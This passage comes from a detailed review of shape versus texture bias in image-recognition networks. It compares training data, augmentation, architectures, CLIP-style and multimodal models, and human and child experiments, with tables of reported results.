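$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\,T^2 L_{\text{teacher}}$$

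where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual error on the correct labels and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's for the same picture. The temperature $T$, set to 3, evens out both sets of probabilities so that the teacher's less likely guesses count for more. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the student imitates the teacher. The researchers compared an ordinary network ($\alpha = 0$) with a student that learned from both sources ($\alpha = 0.2$) and one that learned only from the teacher ($\alpha = 1$).

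On the conflict images, both students were much more shape-biased than the ordinary network and nearly as shape-biased as people. They also lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network as Kihara and colleagues cut pictures into finer grids and shuffled the pieces. The researchers claim only that the students' preference shifted toward shape, citing Burgert and colleagues' distinction between preference and reliance.

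The shift again lowered accuracy. The ordinary network classified 73.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.7% for the student that learned from both sources and 53.5% for the student that learned only from the teacher. The teacher classified only 48.4% of its event recordings correctly, so the student that learned only from it had a poor model to imitate. In grayscale, the student that learned from both sources did better than the ordinary network, 64.6% to 62.4%, which suggests that it depended less on color.

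A network might become less dependent on color just by imitating any teacher trained without color. Kihara and colleagues therefore trained other students with teachers that used grayscale or black-and-white pictures. The event-trained students withstood very small adversarial changes better than these students did, so the lack of color does not fully explain the effect. This comparison covers only adversarial changes, so it is less direct evidence that event data matter for shape bias. The event data were also recorded from still pictures on a monitor, so they lack the depth and wide range of brightness that an event camera would capture outdoors.

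The students' errors on corrupted images are consistent with a reliance on edges. They kept a larger share of their accuracy than the ordinary network under heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, but a smaller share under heavy pixelation, which breaks contours into blocks.

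## Architecture, training objective and scale

Altering the training photographs and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape bias by about 43 points. In most experiments, changing only the architecture or only the training objective has moved it much less. Many of the newest large models have a much stronger shape bias than ResNet-50. They also differ from it in size, training data, objective and often in how they give their answers, so it is hard to attribute the stronger bias to any one of these differences.

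### Convolution, brain-like designs and sparse activations

Replacing convolution with local attention did not reduce the texture bias of a ResNet-50 tested by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Convolution was a plausible cause of the bias because each filter covers only a small part of the image. In the modified network, attention over a neighborhood of 7 by 7 positions replaced every convolution. This network had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. It named the shape for 12.8% of images, compared with 14.4% for the ordinary network, and the texture for 50.7%, compared with 47.7%.

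Attention by itself does not reduce the texture bias. The experiment does not show whether locality matters, because both networks combined information from small neighborhoods.

The researchers also tested three CORnet networks, which are modeled on the visual areas of the primate brain. Unlike people, all three favored texture over shape. CORnet-Z, the simplest, had a shape bias of 14.9%. CORnet-S, which scored highest on a benchmark of similarity to primate brains and behavior, had 20.3%. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into the network, had 36.7%.

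The figure for CORnet-R is higher than that of any of the four architectures that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained with random crops, the highest of which was AlexNet's 28.2%. It is hard to attribute this to the recurrent connections, because the researchers used trained networks published by the CORnet team, and the training may also have differed. CORnet-R also matched neither cue on 46.6% of the images.

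*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) describes an operation that keeps only a network's strongest activations, for example the top 10% or 20%. Adding it to an already trained AlexNet or VGG-16 made the network at least as shape-biased as the best vision transformers in the comparison. The weights and training images stayed the same, so the network must already have had the features it needed to answer by shape. Mummadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rescaling the filters of a ResNet-18. However, the 2023 paper measured shape bias as the usual ratio of shape answers to shape and texture answers combined, which would also rise if the operation mainly removed texture answers.

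### Training objectives

The many dog breeds among ImageNet's labels may themselves encourage a preference for texture. If so, a network that learns without the labels should be less texture-biased. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 with several *self-supervised* objectives, which need no labels:

- In rotation prediction, the network has to tell whether a picture is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
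- The exemplar objective rewards similar representations for altered copies of the same picture.
- BigBiGAN trains an image generator together with a network that works in the opposite direction, from pictures to codes.
- SimCLR uses contrastive learning.

These networks do not output classes, so the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels. They did the same with the supervised networks, which keeps the comparison fair, but labels therefore influenced the last step for every network. The table gives percentages, and the last three columns are for ResNet-50.

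| Objective | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 29.8 | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 | 75.8 |
| Rotation | 47.0 | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 | 44.4 |
| Exemplar | 29.9 | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 | 41.8 |
| BigBiGAN | not tested | 31.9 | 17.7 | 37.7 | 55.4 |
| SimCLR | not tested | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 | 69.2 |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentations | not tested | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 | 76.3 |

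Rotation prediction raised the shape bias of both architectures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that a texture that looks the same at every angle does not help with this task. But ResNet-50 gave the shape answer about as often as before, and almost all of its gain came from giving fewer texture answers. Its answer matched neither cue on 56% of the images, and it was much less accurate on ImageNet.

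SimCLR's shape bias was 15 points higher than that of ordinary supervised training, but the difference seems to come from its augmentations rather than its objective. SimCLR uses random crops, color distortion and blur, and the last two also raise the shape bias of supervised networks. A ResNet-50 trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentations had a shape bias of 40.4%, which was 18.5 points higher than with ordinary supervised training and 3.4 points higher than with SimCLR.

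The control also copied the rest of SimCLR's training, including its 1,000 epochs. In the augmentation experiments, tripling the training time alone added 7 points, so longer training may account for part of the 18.5 points. Even then, the objective would have contributed little or nothing.

AlexNet had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 under every objective that the researchers tried on both networks, by 8 points with labels and by about 15 points with rotation prediction and the exemplar objective. The two networks differ in depth, in the layers they use and in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which design choice caused the gap. AlexNet is the less accurate of the two, whereas among more recent architectures the more accurate ones tend to be more shape-biased.

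### Transformers against convolutional networks in 2021

Vision transformers can connect distant patches from the first layer, unlike the modified ResNet-50 with local attention. In 2021, several teams found that vision transformers prefer shape more strongly than convolutional networks do. Most of these comparisons used the same training data for both, but fewer matched network size or training method.

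In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues tested four vision transformers and a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes. The transformers were more shape-biased on the conflict images, but even the smallest had over three times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as the ResNet. One transformer and the ResNet both became more shape-biased after further training on photographs augmented with changes such as rotation, blur, noise and color distortion.

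*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. After training on ImageNet, DeiT-S had the higher shape bias. DeiT is a training recipe for transformers that relies on heavy augmentation, which could explain some of the difference.

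They also trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet without the additional augmentation. Its shape bias was 93%, compared with 81% for Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 had started from pretrained weights, so this is not a clean comparison either. As in earlier cases, the transformer lost accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifying only 52.5% correctly.

To reduce this loss, Naseer and colleagues gave the transformer two outputs. A vision transformer normally collects the information for its answer in a class token, an extra list of numbers that passes through the layers along with the patches. The researchers added a shape token and trained it to imitate a ResNet-50 that had learned from stylized images. In the small transformer, the class token had a shape bias of 39% and an ImageNet accuracy of 75.3%, while the shape token had a shape bias of 47% and an accuracy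 of 67.7%. The same patch features could therefore support two preferences, which is further evidence that a preference can change without much change in what a network represents.

Augmentation caused a similar problem for comparisons of robustness. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, reaching 76.8% and 76.9% accuracy. They then pasted small patches of texture, chosen to cause mistakes, onto the pictures. DeiT-S still classified 47.7% of the pictures correctly, and ResNet-50 only 19.7%.

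The transformer's apparent advantage came from data augmentation rather than its architecture, so it is not strong evidence that transformers depend less on texture. The transformer had been trained with RandAug, which applies random standard alterations, and with MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of pictures (CutMix pastes a piece of one into another). When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%. With both CutMix and RandAug it reached 52.4%, higher than the transformer's.

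On Stylized-ImageNet, by contrast, DeiT-S was 4.7 points more accurate than ResNet-50 when each network had its default training. Bai and colleagues report that changes to the training had only minor effects on such tests, and they attribute the advantage to the transformer's attention-based design. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) partly supports them. It trained all its networks with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe, and a ResNet with stronger convolutional layers was still less robust than DeiT-S. Neither study measured shape bias, and accuracy on stylized images can be high or low for reasons other than shape bias.

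The most direct evidence on shape bias comes from *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which compares a small vision transformer with a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet with several kinds of augmentation. StyleAug, which randomly changes the style of the training images, gave the highest shape bias in both networks. Adding a loss that penalizes a network for giving different answers to altered copies of the same image also tended to increase shape bias in both. ResNet-50 was still much less shape-biased than the transformer, so some of the transformer's greater shape bias seems to come from its architecture.

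It is not clear which part of the transformer design increases shape bias. Results from the local-attention ResNet suggest that attention alone is not enough, and *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) suggests that it may not be necessary either. That paper includes MLP-Mixers, which cut the image into patches as transformers do but exchange information between them through fully connected layers. Many of the transformers had about the same shape bias as the MLP-Mixers, and both were more shape-biased than convolutional networks. This is only a hint that the patches or the early exchange of information across the whole image are responsible, because the networks were downloaded and had been trained differently.

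Evidence against the second possibility is weak. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) restricted attention in trained transformers to nearby patches, and ImageNet accuracy fell gradually. But results from BagNet had already shown that local information is nearly enough for ImageNet, so this experiment provides little evidence about conflict images.

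### Patch size and the number of parameters

Transformers usually cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 196 or 49 patches for a 224-pixel image. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared transformers of three sizes with ResNets. Each network had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. They measured only the shape match, which depended more on patch size than on the number of parameters and was higher with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel patches. They suggest that larger patches may preserve more of an object's shape. On nearly all their other tests, larger networks did better.

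*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports the same effect of patch size for two versions of DeiT-B. The version with 32-pixel patches classified images by shape more often, although it was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *FlexiViT* (2022) introduces a single transformer that can work with many patch sizes. Larger patches also raised its shape bias, but mainly because it recognized texture less often rather than shape more often.

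The two accounts may both be right. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared separate networks, each trained with one patch size, and such a network might learn more about shape when larger patches make fine detail harder to use. A network that switches between patch sizes keeps the same weights and may simply lose detail as the patches grow. In either case, using larger patches does not show that a network is better at combining information about the whole object.

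Studies disagree on whether shape bias increases with model size. *Delving Deep* reports that larger transformers are more shape-biased, while *Exploring Corruption Robustness* found no relationship between shape bias and the number of parameters. In the second study, DeiT-tiny had about a fifth as many parameters as ResNet-50 but a slightly higher shape bias (29.4% versus 26.2%). The largest vision transformer, with 304 million parameters, had a shape bias of 55.4%. Downloaded networks of different sizes often also differ in their training data, which can create or hide a trend.

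### ConvNeXt, Swin, CLIP and DINOv2

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares it with a vision transformer, using versions of each trained on labels and versions trained with *CLIP*, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. CLIP training raised the shape bias by 7% for one architecture and 12% for the other. The transformer was more shape-biased under both kinds of training, but only marginally so with CLIP, which suggests that architecture has less effect on shape bias under CLIP training.

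Measurements by Burgert and colleagues in 2025 support the same conclusion. Without local shape, a ConvNeXt kept 61% of its accuracy, nearly as much as an ordinary vision transformer and a ResNet-50 with modern training, although the transformer had about three times as many parameters as either of the others. DeiT kept 73%, 9 points more than the ordinary vision transformer, which has the same number of parameters and differs mainly in training. Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, kept 71%.

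The ranking of transformers also depends on the test. In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary vision transformer with Swin and CMT, a transformer with built-in convolutions. Swin and CMT both gather local information before combining it across the image, and they were more sensitive to shape than the ordinary transformer when shape images contained no competing texture. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, CMT differed little from the ordinary transformer and Swin had a lower shape bias.

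Kim and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, freezing each network and training a linear classifier on top of it with ImageNet. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures without captions or labels. On the conflict images, all three DINOv2 networks but only one of the three OpenCLIP networks had a shape preference significantly above 50%. On the separate shape and texture images of REFINED-BIAS, all six networks preferred shape.

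DINOv2, which is self-supervised, learned a shape preference without language. Its shape bias is much higher than Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found with self-supervised training in 2020. This is weak evidence that the training objective caused the difference, because DINOv2 also has a different architecture, more data and its own augmentations.

### Captions and very large models

CLIP can classify a picture without a trained classifier by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a clock" and choosing the closest. In 2024, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested a range of such models on the conflict images in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* A large CLIP model, EVA01-CLIP-g/14, had a shape bias of 66%, compared with 22.3% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. It matched one of the two cues on 88% of the images, and ResNet-50 did so on 67%.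 The CLIP model's higher shape bias therefore reflects many more shape answers, on about 58% of the images compared with about 15% for ResNet-50.

Model size does not explain the differences among these models very well. EVA02-CLIP-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and takes larger input images, had a shape bias of 58%, while two smaller models from the same series had 66%.

One CLIP model's shape bias fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet. The architecture and image size stayed the same, but the training data and objective changed, and a trained classifier replaced comparison with phrases as the way of choosing a label. The result does not show which of these changes caused the drop, but it fits the view that classifying ImageNet's labels rewards the use of texture. It also shows that a shape-biased network can lose that bias with further training.

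ViT-22B, a model with 22 billion parameters, had the highest shape bias reported for a vision transformer in this period. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* cites a figure of 87%, from work published in 2023 by Mostafa Dehghani and coworkers. No experiment has compared ViT-22B with a smaller network that had the same data, objective and image size, so the result cannot be attributed to the number of parameters alone. It is nevertheless often taken as evidence that scale moves networks toward a preference for shape. The result for EVA02-CLIP-8B is another reason for caution about extrapolating from ViT-22B.

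### Language guidance in ordinary training

Captions come with enormous datasets, so it is difficult to tell what the language itself contributes. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026), Gowda, Jain and colleagues isolated that contribution better by training networks on ordinary labeled pictures with a frozen language model as an additional source of guidance.

Their explicit method starts from a written description of each class, which the language model turns into a list of numbers. For a batch of $N$ pictures, let $S_v$ be the table of similarities between the network's features for every pair of pictures, and $S_l$ the table of similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The network then minimizes

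$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\left\|S_v - S_l\right\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Two photographs of leopards share a description, so their entry in $S_l$ is 1. If the network's features for the two have a similarity of 0.6, the pair adds $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$ to the sum. The network can reduce this by making the features more alike, even if the leopards differ in pose, lighting or background.

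The implicit method has no additional loss. It inserts a frozen language-model block between the image network and the classifier, with small trainable layers to connect them.

Gowda and colleagues made their own conflict images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Both methods produced a marked shift from texture answers to shape answers, and both lost less accuracy than the ordinary network as the repainting grew stronger. The explicit method is the cleaner test because it changes only the loss. The implicit method also adds layers and uses the AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent, so the language block may not be responsible for its whole effect.

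It is less clear why language should favor shape, since a description of a leopard may well mention its spots. The similarity loss may help mainly by drawing together pictures of the same class, which it would do with any set of distinct class descriptions. A control with meaningless descriptions would help settle this.

Language guidance helped little against a strong color cue. In one test, each of ten classes of small photographs had its own color tint. Accuracy was 16.5% for the ordinary network, 18.2% for the explicit method and 18.5% for the implicit one. Guessing would give 10%. Guidance helped more with the bird and background problem, where accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% and 20.2% with the two methods, which is still very poor.

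The benefit also depended on the architecture. On 100 ImageNet classes, explicit guidance raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.6%, but raised a vision transformer's only from 54.8% to 56.2%. Gowda and colleagues suggest that attention may already capture part of what the language provides. The transformer was also far less accurate without guidance, so it may have had too little data.

### Models that answer in words

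Multimodal chat models take a picture and a written question and answer in text. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues found that the preference of such models between shape and texture shifts with the prompt. The weights stay fixed, so the shift must come from how the model uses the information in the picture. Wording mattered little for the CLIP models, which only compare pictures with phrases. Replacing a set of 80 phrases with the bare class name lowered the shape bias of EVA02-CLIP-8B from 58.3% to 56.6%.

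*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (autumn 2026) tests newer models on a different conflict, the Stroop test, in which a color word appears in ink of another color. CLIP, SigLIP-2, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and several other models overwhelmingly followed the word over the ink. With more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, CLIP's answer depended on which cue was more prominent. It tended to follow the word on text-heavy signs and the color in pictures with icons or strong colors. Prominence has a similar effect in simpler networks.

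ImageNet-trained networks had little reason to learn to use words in pictures as a cue, so these results don't show whether the models would choose shape or texture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tests models on pictures of objects whose color conflicts with the usual color the models learned from text. On clear images, the models reported the color in the picture 64% to 79% of the time.

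In another experiment in the same work, models received an image and a text that gave slightly different values for a quantity. From each model's errors with one cue at a time, the researchers calculated how much weight an ideal observer would give each cue, then compared the model's actual weights with these. A slope of 1 means that the model's weights change exactly as much as the ideal ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B both had slopes of 0.99, while Idefics3-8B had 0.30 and Phi-4-multimodal 0.23. At least between a picture and a text, some current models therefore adjust well to a cue's reliability, and others hardly adjust.

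### Ranking the factors

The table lists the changes in order of their effect on shape bias and includes only comparisons that kept most other things fixed. The CLIP figures are from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, and the others are from Hermann, Chen and Kornblith.

| Change | Shape bias before (%) | Shape bias after (%) | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a CLIP model further on ImageNet | 59.8 | 32.1 | Objective and way of answering |
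| Adding SimCLR's augmentations to supervised training | 21.9 | 40.4 | Training settings |
| Predicting rotations instead of labels (ResNet-50) | 21.9 | 32.3 | ImageNet accuracy fell by 31 points |
| Using ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet | 29.8 | 21.9 | Depth, size and accuracy |
| Using SimCLR's objective instead of labels, with the same augmentations | 40.4 | 37.0 | Nothing intended |
| Using local attention instead of convolution | 23.2 | 20.2 | Nothing intended |
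| Rewording the phrases for a CLIP model | 58.3 | 56.6 | Nothing |

Training data, including both the choice of images and their augmentation, has the largest effect on which cue a network learns. The rank of vision transformers is uncertain. With matched augmentation, their lead over ResNet-50 was large, which would rank the choice of architecture family well above the choice between attention and convolution. Model size cannot be ranked because none of these comparisons varied it alone.

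The test images can matter as much as any of these factors. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini et al., 2022) faded out the background texture. With a completely white background, the vision transformers, a CLIP model and a network trained on video from a child's head camera had shape biases of 70% to 80%. A ResNet-50 with random weights was also fairly strongly shape-biased, whatever the background.

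## Comparison with people

Adults classify the conflict images almost entirely by shape, and children as young as four do nearly the same. Most networks rely less on shape, but the gap depends on the test. Many networks prefer shape in the kind of test psychologists use with children, and many people prefer color to shape when learning new categories.

### Adults on the conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues tested 97 people in nine experiments, with each person taking part in only one. Each trial began with a small square in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds. The image followed for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of random noise for another 200. The researchers added the noise to limit the signals that later stages of the visual system send back to earlier ones, because the networks they tested process an image in a single forward pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to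 click on one of 16 icons, one for each category.

Everyone first practiced on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer. For the conflict images, the main instructions favored neither cue. They asked people to click on the object category they saw and told them there was "no right or wrong answer". The table lists all nine experiments.

| Images | Instructions | People | Images per person | Median response time (ms) |
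|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Neutral | 5 | 160 | 772 |
| Grayscale | Neutral | 5 | 160 | 811 |
| Textures only | Neutral | 5 | 48 | 769 |
| Silhouettes | Neutral | 10 | 160 | 861 |
| Edge drawings | Neutral | 10 | 160 | 791 |
| Conflict images | Neutral | 10 | 1,280 | 828 |
| Conflict images | Answer by texture | 10 | 1,280 | 942 |
| Conflict images | Answer by shape | 10 | 1,280 | 827 |
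| Silhouettes cut from textures | Neutral | 32 | 160 | 881 |

The well-known shape bias of 95.9% for people comes from only ten adults in their twenties, each of whom classified all 1,280 images in a 47-minute session.

Like the networks' scores, the 95.9% counts only answers that matched the shape or the texture, so someone who named the shape of 70% of the images and the texture of 3% would also score 95.9%. People probably named the shape of far fewer than 95.9% of the images, since they got only 78% of the shapes right in Kim and colleagues' test.

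The instructions made little difference. People told to answer by shape gave almost the same answers as people with neutral instructions, which suggests that people use shape by default. People told to ignore the shape and answer by texture still had a substantial shape bias and took about a tenth of a second longer to respond. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. Part of the difficulty may come from the images, since people in Kim and colleagues' test often failed to identify the textures.

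Style transfer does not explain people's preference, because the 32 people who saw silhouettes cut from textures also preferred shape.

### The response icons

The icons on the response screen were silhouettes of the 16 objects. Burgert and colleagues object that a person who is unsure which cue to use may look for the icon that resembles the picture, and a silhouette can resemble it only in shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, by Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, raises the same possibility. People may have recognized both the cat and the elephant skin, found the question ambiguous, and used the icons to decide.

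The other experiments provide some evidence against a strong effect of the icons. The five people who saw only textures recognized nearly all of them, so the silhouette icons did not stop them from naming an elephant by its skin. But those images had no competing shape, and the icons could still influence answers when both cues are present. The experiment in which people had to answer by texture is also inconclusive, because either an influence from the icons or a real difficulty in ignoring shape would produce a persistent shape bias.

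In their own study, Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons on the response screen with category names in alphabetical order and added a "not clear" button for images that people could not recognize. They used this screen for photographs with one cue suppressed, not for conflict images, so their results do not show whether the 95.9% depends on the icons. A direct test would show the same conflict images to two groups, one choosing from icons and the other from names.

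The wording of the question may also matter, because it asked for the object's category. A cat with elephant skin is arguably still a cat-shaped object with a strange surface. People may answer by shape partly because of what they think an object's name refers to, and psychologists have studied how children learn this.

### The naming task for children

The standard task comes from a 1988 study by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. As Tartaglini and colleagues describe it, the experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object and gives it an invented name, such as "dax". The experimenter then shows the child other objects, each matching the first in only one respect, such as shape, size, color or texture, and asks which is also a dax.

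From about the age of two, children tend to match solid objects by shape. This preference becomes stronger as they gain experience with objects and words, and by adulthood shape seems to be the main cue for recognizing familiar categories. Psychologists disagree about how much the preference helps children learn words. Cimpian and Markman found that children relied on shape less when they had other ways to categorize the objects. Smith and Samuelson replied that this experiment used categories whose names the children already knew.

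Children also prefer shape on the style-transfer images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report an average shape bias of 88% for 21 children aged four to six, so the preference is nearly at the adult level before most children start school. The older groups had only 8 to 12 children each. The paper gives the adult sample as 97, which is the total for all nine experiments of Geirhos and colleagues.

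The naming task and the conflict test measure different things, so a learner could have a strong preference in one and a weak one in the other. In the naming task, a child decides which other objects a new word applies to, and the objects are unfamiliar, so there is no category to recognize. In the conflict test, a person recognizes one of 16 familiar categories in a picture that combines cues from two of them.

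### Networks on the children's task

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested one-shot learning models, which learn to recognize a new category from a single example. The models had trained on ImageNet, and the researchers based their test images on those from the psychological experiments. Like children, the models tended to categorize objects by shape rather than color.

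This result does not contradict the preference for texture, because the test did not set shape against texture. It differs from the results on synthetic training sets, where networks usually relied on color over shape, probably because color is much less reliable in ImageNet than in those sets.

Ritter and colleagues also found that the strength of the preference varied greatly between models that differed only in their random seed, although these models classified about equally well. It even changed within a single model during training. As with the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in mazes, a single network may therefore be a poor guide to the preference its architecture usually produces.

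In 2018, Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake reported that simple neural networks can learn a shape bias from very few examples. Later work similarly found that AlexNet and ResNet-50 readily learn shape when images are labeled by shape.

Tartaglini and colleagues designed a version of the naming task that sets shape against texture. Each trial has three images: an anchor, which plays the part of the dax, an image with the same shape but a different texture, and an image with the same texture but a different shape. The researchers pass each image through a network and record the activations just before the output layer. Let $a$, $s$ and $t$ be these lists of activations for the anchor, the shape match and the texture match. The network makes a shape choice if

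$$\cos(a, s) > \cos(a, t), \qquad \text{where } \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The shape bias is the share of all trials with a shape choice, whereas the usual ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue. The method needs no class labels, so it works for untrained networks and for objects that no network has trained on.

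On the original conflict images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape in 2% of trials, compared with about 20% in the classification test. When Tartaglini and colleagues replaced the texture around the object with white, the same network chose shape slightly more often than texture. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, chose the shape in nearly 100% of trials.

Tartaglini and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the original classification procedure for the label-trained networks, and the pattern was very similar. The difference from the style-transfer results therefore comes from the images, which have clean backgrounds, rather than from the change in procedure.

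Networks can still prefer texture when the background is clean. Geirhos and colleagues' cut-out silhouettes stood on white, and their networks leaned toward texture, though less than on the style-transfer images. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that cutting a silhouette out of a texture image erases the contours inside the object and can bring in recognizable pieces of the texture category. The style-transferred cat in their own images kept these contours.

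The white background may also favor shape unfairly. A ResNet-50 with random weights, which had learned nothing about objects, preferred shape on these images. The anchor and the shape match came from the same photograph of a cat in the same position, so they overlapped almost pixel for pixel. The researchers therefore changed the size of the objects and moved them to random positions. All the networks still preferred shape, though their scores varied more.

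The closest match to the children's task used 16 simple shapes and 16 photographed textures, none of them from the networks' training categories. Each of the 256 combinations served as an anchor, with 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, for a total of 57,600 trials. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time, as expected from a test that favors neither cue. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the ImageNet-trained vision transformer and CLIP all chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts. But most networks chose shape less often as the objects grew larger, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes.

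On the style-transfer images, the untrained ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape, while the ImageNet-trained one almost always chose texture. On the new shapes at random positions, the trained network chose shape more often than the untrained one. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNet training gives a network a general preference for texture.

Adults chose the shape even on the original images, where texture also covered the background. The textured background explains part of the networks' texture bias, but not why it affects networks so much more than people. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings.

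### Training people and networks on the same images

Tests on familiar objects such as cats cannot separate a general preference for shape from what people have learned about those objects. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (*Feature blindness*, 2022) avoided this problem by teaching people and networks the same five invented categories. In the training images, more than one cue predicted the category, as in the synthetic training sets for networks.

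Each image showed a figure of 30 to 55 colored patches, grouped into five straight segments. Each category had its own shape, defined by the arrangement of the segments. Each category also had a second cue. Depending on the experiment, this was the color and location of a single patch, the color of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the color of the whole figure. All other properties varied at random.

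In each experiment, 25 people had 300 training trials. On each trial, they saw an image for one second, guessed its category, and were told the right answer. Test images then separated the cues, for example by combining the shape of one category with the segment color of another, or by scattering the segments so that only the second cue remained. A person who had learned the shape would do well on the first kind of image and no better than chance, 20%, on the second.

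In half of the experiments, both cues always predicted the category. In the other half, the second cue was always present, but one training image in five had no coherent shape. Someone who used only shape would have to guess on those images and would be right about 84% of the time overall, while someone who used the second cue could always be right. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment that used only the second cue.

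| Second cue | Both cues always present | Shape missing from 20% of images | Accuracy with the second cue alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and location of one patch | People used shape | People used shape | 17 |
| Color of one segment | People used shape | People used shape | 21 |
| Average patch size | People used shape | People used shape | 52 |
| Color of the whole figure | 12 used shape, 13 used color | 7 used shape, 18 used color | 99 |

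People kept using shape when another cue was more reliable, unless that cue was the color of the whole figure. In the first three rows, they performed at chance on test images that contained only the second cue, so they had learned nothing about it. Even in the color experiment, hardly anyone learned both cues.

The networks behaved differently from people. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on the new images learned something about shape in most experiments, but followed the second cue when the two conflicted. When shape was missing from some images, it relied almost entirely on the second cue. When there was no shape to learn, it learned all four of the other cues. AlexNet and VGG-16 showed the same pattern.

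Malhotra and colleagues compared both learners with a statistical model that has no preference between cues. From the training trials, the model counts how often each value of a cue occurs in each category. If value $k$ of cue $f$ has occurred $N_k$ times in category $c$, the model estimates its probability as

$$p(x_f = k \mid c) = \frac{N_k + 1}{\sum_v (N_v + 1)}$$

where the sum runs over all values of that cue. For instance, after 60 images of a category that all had the same shape, the probability of that shape is 61/65, or 94%, because there are five shapes. To classify a new image, the model multiplies these probabilities over all the cues and picks the category with the highest result. It learned both cues in every experiment, so the training images contained enough information to do so. Neither people nor networks used all of it.

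People could see the cues they failed to learn. In a pilot study, they could point out the position of a single patch quite precisely. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which cue to use, showed them examples, extended the viewing time to three seconds and raised the pay, but people still could not learn the categories from one patch or one segment. The researchers suggest that these cues demand too much of working memory. To find out which of five segment colors matters, a person has to remember all five and compare them across many images, while a network has no such limit.

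This experiment is the closest human parallel to the synthetic training sets, but it did not test shape against a surface texture like elephant skin. Average patch size was the nearest thing to a texture among the second cues, so the results are better evidence about shape against small local details than about shape against texture. The color of the whole figure is the easiest cue to compare with the network results. In Trifeature, networks represented color better than shape, while roughly half of the people in this experiment chose color when color and shape were equally reliable.

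The amount of training also differed, since the networks trained on 2,000 images until their error stopped falling. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control every difference. They got similar results from people when they cut the viewing time to 100 milliseconds and gave 450 training trials, but some people might switch to the more reliable cue after much longer training.

### A bias people bring and a bias people learn

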